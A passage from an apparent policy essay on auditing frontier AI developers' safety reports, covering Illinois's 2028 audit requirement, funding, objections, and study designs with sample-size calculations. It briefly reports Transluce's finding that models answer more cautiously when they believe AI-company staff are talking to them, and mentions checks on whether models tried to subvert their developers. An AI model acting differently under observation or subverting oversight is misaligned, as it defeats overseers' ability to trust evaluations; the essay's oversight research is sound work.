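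The pool could be small, since six level 2 audits with backchecks would cost about $7.2 million a year. Six developers that just met Illinois's revenue threshold would have a combined revenue of $3 billion, so a levy of 0.24% of revenue would cover the full cost. Legislators would still have to create the levy, and whoever assigned the auditors would have to know which auditors could do the work. Brundage and colleagues also list insurers and business customers as possible payers, but they don't recommend any one model because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

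### Objections to deeper audits

Giving auditors deeper access means more people could leak or steal a developer's secrets. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies, and an auditor who works for several developers could carry information between rivals. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and devices. Software can also let them test a model without seeing its parameters. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

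This objection is weaker against the remedies for displacement than against audits in general. An auditor who reconciles chip time or compares sign-off dates with release dates needs totals, job lists and file histories, which would be much less valuable to a thief than the model itself. Dividing the secrets among several auditors would also help, as long as one of them could still see all the totals.

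The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on this kind of safety evaluation at the end of 2025. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research's plan to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims. That is two person-years of work. If each of the five channels took as much effort at each of six developers, the audits would need 60 people working full-time for a year, a large share of the existing workforce. Auditing two randomly chosen channels at each developer would need 24.

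AI tools could help auditors, but they aren't yet reliable enough to replace them. According to Mother Jones, the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Much of the work against displacement doesn't require an AI expert. Ordinary accountants could compare bills, dates and signatures, leaving AI specialists free to examine models. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. He may be right about audits of whether a model is safe, but checking whether a report matches a log takes fewer kinds of expertise.

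False reassurance is probably the most serious objection, because a misleading audit can be worse than none. OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors show how this might happen. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Someone who hears only that four independent groups are checking OpenAI would probably imagine more thorough checks than the ones Von Arx describes.

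Models may also behave better when auditors are testing them. Krywko reports that Transluce, another of the four assessors, found that models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employees. The average effects were small, but an auditor would be wise to run some tests that look like ordinary customer traffic.

The best response is for auditors to publish the limits of their work as prominently as their findings. Apollo Research plans to list the questions it couldn't assess. It can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can also say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Brundage and colleagues would also have an audit's conclusions expire when the model or its safeguards change materially. These measures would help careful readers more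 than people who see only a headline saying that a company passed.

Audits would also be a heavy burden for small firms. A $1 million audit would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million a year, compared with 0.2% for the smallest company that Illinois will audit. Exempting small developers is reasonable, but it leaves their reports unchecked, and a small company can still train a dangerous model. A pool could pay for brief checks of a few randomly chosen small developers each year, which would give all of them some reason to report accurately.

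Finally, an official audit might lead other people to pay less attention, as the reanalysis of the Indonesian road experiment suggested. An auditor could counter this by naming the channels she didn't examine, so journalists and researchers would know where to look. Employees also need a way to raise concerns. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Illinois will require large developers to run an anonymous reporting process, with monthly updates to the employee who reported and quarterly summaries to directors. But nobody knows whether employees will use it more or less once the audits begin, so researchers should count the reports from the start.

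### What Illinois could show in 2028

In Illinois, no auditor has to check the reports that large developers make in 2027, but from 2028 an auditor must examine many such reports. This gives researchers an unusually clear date for a before-and-after comparison.

Researchers could take a random sample of claims from each year, compare them with the original logs and see whether a smaller share was false in 2028 than in 2027. Because they will have no legal right to see the logs in 2027, they could ask developers to preserve that year's records, with copies outside the company, and check the claims once they have an agreement for access.

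Even so, a fall in false claims in 2028 would be hard to interpret. Developers know that the audits are coming and that an auditor might look at older records, so some may correct their reports early. This would reduce false claims in 2027 and make the effect of the audits look smaller.

Voluntary checks cause a similar problem because some audits will already be under way in 2027. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments that confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will run two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce looks for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. METR is also embedded at Anthropic, so the comparison would mostly show what a legally required audit adds to voluntary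 ones.

Several other rules will change at about the same time. New York's law takes effect on the same day as Illinois's, which also introduces the new reporting process for employees. California's new rules on auditors and verifiers also have deadlines in 2027. If developers report more accurately in 2028, any of these changes could be the cause.

Levi and colleagues explain that the audit duty begins 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, if that is after 1 January 2028. Researchers could compare a company that qualifies later with the ones already under audit. But there might be only one or two late qualifiers, and a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue is probably changing in many other ways.

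### How many claims a study would need

The number of AI developers would be a problem for a study of audits even if nothing else changed in 2028. Such a study might compare an audited group with an unaudited one, looking for a fall in false claims as large as the one in Gujarat, from about 29% to 6%.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. These choices put the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 into the standard formula for the number of claims in each group:

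n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.29 × 0.71 + 0.06 × 0.94) / (0.29 − 0.06)² ≈ 39

A study would therefore need to backcheck about 39 claims per group if the claims were independent. But the same people write many of a developer's claims under the same pressures, so if one is false, others are more likely to be false too.

Suppose each developer contributes 10 claims and the correlation between claims from the same developer is 0.2. The number of claims must rise by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8, which gives 109 claims per group, or 11 developers per group and 22 in total. Williams and Freund counted only 12 companies with published safety frameworks, including Anthropic, and few of those are at the frontier.

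Checking more claims at each developer helps less than one might expect.

| Claims checked per developer | Developers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11 |
| 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 9 |
| No limit | 8 |

Nobody has measured the correlation for AI developers, and the number of developers needed depends heavily on it. With 10 claims per developer, a correlation of 0.05 would require 6 developers per group, and a correlation of 0.5 would require 22. The formula also somewhat underestimates the number needed when there are so few developers.

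Audits of AI developers may also have a smaller effect than the one in Gujarat, because the old system there was very bad and AI developers may make fewer false claims to begin with. If audits cut false claims from 29% to 15%, a study would need 134 independent claims per group. With the original correlation of 0.2, it would need 374 claims from 38 developers. A study with six developers that found no significant difference would therefore provide very little evidence about whether audits work.

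### A study within each developer

A more practical study would compare claims within the same company. At the start of the year, a random draw could decide which of a developer's planned claims an auditor will certainly check. The developer would know the result, so the audit could influence what it wrote. At the end of the year, a separate team would backcheck a random sample of both the selected claims and the rest purely for research, as the engineering colleges did at control plants in Gujarat. The team would still need permission to report an immediate danger.

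This comparison controls for differences in honesty between developers. With the same assumptions, the number of claims needed per group falls from 39 to about 32. Six developers with 12 claims each would provide 36 per group, which is feasible. The result would apply mainly to those six companies, but they might well be the ones that matter most.

But displacement can distort the result. Suppose 29% of claims are false at first. After the draw, the share falls to 6% among audited claims and rises to 40% among the others, because the developer has moved its misreporting. Comparing the two groups would suggest a benefit of 34 percentage points, although the audit reduced false claims by only 23 points where it applied. If the groups are the same size, the displacement ratio is (40 − 29) / (29 − 6), or about 0.48. Audits can also make a developer more careful everywhere, in which case the comparison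 would understate the benefit.

Researchers can separate these effects only if they know how accurate each channel was before the audits began. They should therefore measure the accuracy of all five channels beforehand, including those that nobody plans to audit.

| Channel | A possible baseline |
|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Share of published scores that a second team can reproduce from the original logs |
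| Public releases | Share of documented versions that match the live product |
| Internal deployment | Share of reported figures that agree with access logs |
| Training compute | Difference between the reported total and a count from job records |
| Governance records | Share of sign-off dates that match the file histories |

Outsiders could start measuring baselines for public releases now, since that channel requires the least access. The other baselines need the developers' cooperation, and a developer that expects bad results may refuse. A regulator could make access for baselines a condition of some benefit, such as the right to sell AI to the government. Brundage and colleagues suggest using government purchasing in a similar way to encourage audits.

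The experiment also partly conflicts with the random inspections described earlier. An unannounced draw deters misreporting in every channel, so it leaves no unaudited group for comparison. Announcing the draw creates that group, but it also shows the developer where it can safely misreport for a year. A compromise is to randomly assign channels different odds of inspection, such as 60% for some and 20% for others, and announce those odds. Every channel would then face some risk of inspection, but the smaller difference between the groups would require a larger sample.

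Researchers also need to know which claims a developer would have made without the audit, because a developer could improve its record by leaving out doubtful results. The solution is for the developer to register its tests with an outside body before running them, stating which tests it will run, how many attempts the model gets and how it will score them. If it registers eight tests and publishes results for six, anyone with access to the register can see that two are missing.

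Brundage and colleagues recommend registering audit methods in advance so that auditors can't choose their criteria after seeing the results. Apollo Research has done something close to this by stating its four claims before assessing them, including the claim that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use.

Registration would slow developers down a little. They sometimes have good reasons to change a test, and could then file a dated amendment explaining the change. A dishonest developer might run the tests first and register only those whose results it liked, but a random backcheck could compare the register with the test dates in the job logs.
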